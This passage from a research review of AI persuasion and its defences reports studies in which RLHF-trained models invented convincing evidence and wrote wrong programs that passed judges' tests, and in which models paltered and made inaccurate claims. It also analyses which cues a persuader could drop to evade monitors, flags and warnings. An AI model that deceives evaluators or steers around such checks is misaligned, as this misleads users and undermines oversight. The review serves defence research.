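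Models also moved opinions more when told to focus on facts and evidence (10.6 points) than when told only to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points). Some techniques from psychology did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Post-training (training after a model has learned from its main body of text) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%.

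Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

The most persuasive conversations contain more errors for defences to catch, but those errors may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A persuader might therefore be able to drop its false claims and remain almost as persuasive.

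By a rough calculation, removing false claims would make AI persuasion only slightly weaker. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. Models using it made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so dropping the inaccurate ones without replacing them would reduce the effect by about two points, or an eighth. Replacing them with true claims might not reduce it at all.

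These estimates are uncertain. The 0.3-point figure is a correlation across different instructions. The instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps. Most of the issues were also matters of opinion, on which both sides can usually find true facts, whereas someone arguing for a false answer to a physics question has fewer true facts to use.

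Other work also suggests that AI persuades mainly through facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence. Persuaders may therefore not need emotional pressure, which is a problem for lessons that teach people to spot it and monitors that look for it.

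### Training on human approval

A system can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

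Their evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built from evaluators' judgements on the same kind of task and once with one built from general user preferences. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers:

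| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. When answering the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, so they hadn't become less careful.

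The programming task comes closer than any other experiment with human judges to testing a defence against a model trained to defeat it. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that judges mostly checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. This in effect trained the model against the judges' own way of checking. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which left judges more dependent on those tests. But Wen and colleagues were not testing a defence, and they had no comparison group of judges without one.

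Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training caused much of the effect. The passages were cut so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model saw no passage at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They reran only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problems had also been cut short.

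The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but it matters less for deliberate persuaders. A model that can't find the right answer can earn reward only by making a wrong one convincing, and a persuader told to defend a false conclusion is in much the same position. Whatever the cause, the evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models.

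*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined which kinds of misleading language training encourages. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but in a test about shopping advice the model also made more unverified claims and paltered more, which means it misled people with true statements. A detector of false statements would miss paltering. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback in hindsight instead of immediately, so that a convincing answer that turns out badly earns less reward. This would reduce the incentive to mislead during training, but only if developers want to remove it.

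### Why model audiences are weaker evidence

Testing persuaders on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often train them against other models. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had models try to convince each other of falsehoods, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. No single strategy worked best on every subject. The researchers then trained three persuaders on pairs of successful and failed attempts, which raised the persuaders' success rates with most strategies. This shows that a persuader can learn to choose its strategy, at least against a model with no defence.

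The study by Ju and colleagues is less informative about people. When they reworded the question, the listening models often stopped giving the false answer. A person who had really come to believe that Roth worked in Paris wouldn't change their mind because of the wording, so some of the "persuasion" was probably the listener repeating what it had just read.

Wachowiak and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones in the same four scenarios and found that no single model predicted people's decisions well. Each model's decisions varied too little between conversations. Averaging over several models brought the results closer to people's, but many differences remained. A persuader trained on one such model could learn to exploit a quirk that people don't have, which would make a good defence look useless in the test. It could also miss a weakness that only people have, which would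 make a bad defence look strong.

Some simulations don't include an adaptive attacker either. Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense*, describe a system with one AI agent that writes manipulative text, another that detects it and a third that rewrites it to resist manipulation. Their experiments used an existing set of texts instead of running the attacking agent. Several detectors recognised appeals to authority well but scored below 0.20 out of 1 for distractions from the point at issue. A detector's average score can therefore mislead, because an attacker that could choose its technique could use one the detector usually misses.

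Simulations are more useful for choosing which strategies to test on people, because a researcher can run thousands of conversations and take only the few most damaging strategies to a human trial.

### What a trial with people would need

A human trial would compare judges with and without the defence. In each group, the persuader would be unaware of the defence, informed about it, or trained against it. The trained persuader has to be tested on judges without the defence as well, to show how much persuasiveness it lost by adapting. Some judges should also meet an honest adviser, so that the trial measures underreliance.

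Researchers would overestimate the success of the persuader's best strategy if they chose it and measured it on the same participants, because the strategy that scored highest did so partly by luck. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by choosing their most persuasive combination with one part of the data and estimating its effect with another. A trial of a defence could likewise train the persuader on one group of people and test it on a new group.

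Training on people takes a lot of conversations: the reward model used 56,283. An informed test would need far fewer, so it could come first. It could use human persuaders, who adapt without any training runs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers gave the most persuasive people time to prepare and paid them according to how well they did relative to the AI. A similar bonus for getting past a defence would give people a reason to look for its weaknesses. Success would be a clear warning about the defence, but failure would be only weak evidence that it works, because an AI system might find weaknesses that people missed.

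The trained persuader would be dangerous. For this reason, Guo and colleagues release their generated claims and prompts only on request. A trial could limit the risk by using invented topics, such as the made-up disease in Vicente and Matute's experiments, and by telling participants afterwards what was false.

### Which cues a persuader can give up

Until such a trial is run, the best way to judge a defence is by what it depends on. A defence is fragile if it relies on a cue that the persuader can easily drop.

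| Defence | What it relies on | Could a persuader do without it? | Likely cost to the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection prompts and forced pauses | A flaw the judge can find alone | Yes, on subjects the judge can't check | Low |
| AI-framed questions about logic | A gap between premises and conclusion | Yes, if a premise is false instead | A false premise that somebody could look up |
| Warnings | The judge's knowledge that the source may mislead | No, though it can dispute the warning | More attention to the warning |
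| Error and fallacy flags | Mistakes visible in the text | Yes, with selected true statements | Apparently low on political issues |
| Monitors | Manipulative tactics, or knowing which option is better | The tactics, but not the bad option | Unknown |
| Inoculation | Techniques people have learned to recognise | Yes, if other techniques work as well | Higher the more techniques the lesson covers |

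A defence that catches only bad logic may help the persuader by pushing it towards valid logic. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations of false headlines were more convincing when their logic was valid.

The evidence on emotional appeals is less clear. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning against both factual and emotional persuaders, but they assigned the style in advance, so neither persuader could switch. If factual arguments persuade at least as well as emotional ones, as the British results suggest, inoculating people against emotional manipulation would do little to hinder a persuader on political issues. It could hinder someone selling a bad investment much more, because the facts favour another choice.

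Warnings hold up better in this comparison because they don't depend on any cue in the argument that a persuader could remove. For the same reason, they can't help the judge separate good arguments from bad ones, and their measured effect is small. There may be a general trade-off, because a defence can improve discernment only by responding to differences between true and false arguments, and a persuader can try to remove those differences.

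A defence can still rely on a difference that the persuader can't remove without giving up its aim. A manipulative broker can be calm, polite and accurate about each fund's history, but it still has to recommend the worse fund. A warden that calculates expected returns will detect this regardless of the broker's style. Smith and colleagues gave DISARM a similar advantage by letting it read the agent's hidden plan, which a real persuader could keep hidden. Checking the conclusion is more robust where someone can do it, but people ask AI systems many questions because they can't check the answers.

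### The value of a defence that only partly works

Some defences with poor worst-case protection are still useful. In the invented example, the adapted persuader lost 2.5 of its 15 points because it had to give up its best strategy. Similarly, in computer security, a defence that a skilled attacker can get past can still stop most other people.

Many persuaders will also never adapt. If one in five did, the defence in the example would reduce belief shift by an average of 6.5 points, or 43%, which is much closer to its result against a fixed persuader than to its worst case. And an AI system may give a wrong answer without trying to persuade anyone, in which case a prompt or a flag can help someone notice the error.

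Combining defences could improve worst-case protection if they rely on different cues. Suppose a second defence cut the effect of the fact-heavy strategy from 12.5 points to 8 and didn't change the effects of the others. The largest shift the persuader could still achieve would then be 8 points, and worst-case protection would rise from 17% to 47%. This assumes the defences don't interfere with each other, and combinations have been disappointing in some of the human experiments. Each added defence may also lead people to reject more correct conclusions.

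However, the share of persuaders that adapt may not stay small. Suppose millions of people use a chatbot alongside a monitor, and the developer trains the chatbot on their ratings. Replies that set off the monitor will probably get worse ratings, so the next version will learn to avoid them, even if the developer doesn't know the monitor exists. Some of those replies will have been manipulative, and the chatbot may learn either to be honest instead or to manipulate people only in ways the monitor misses.
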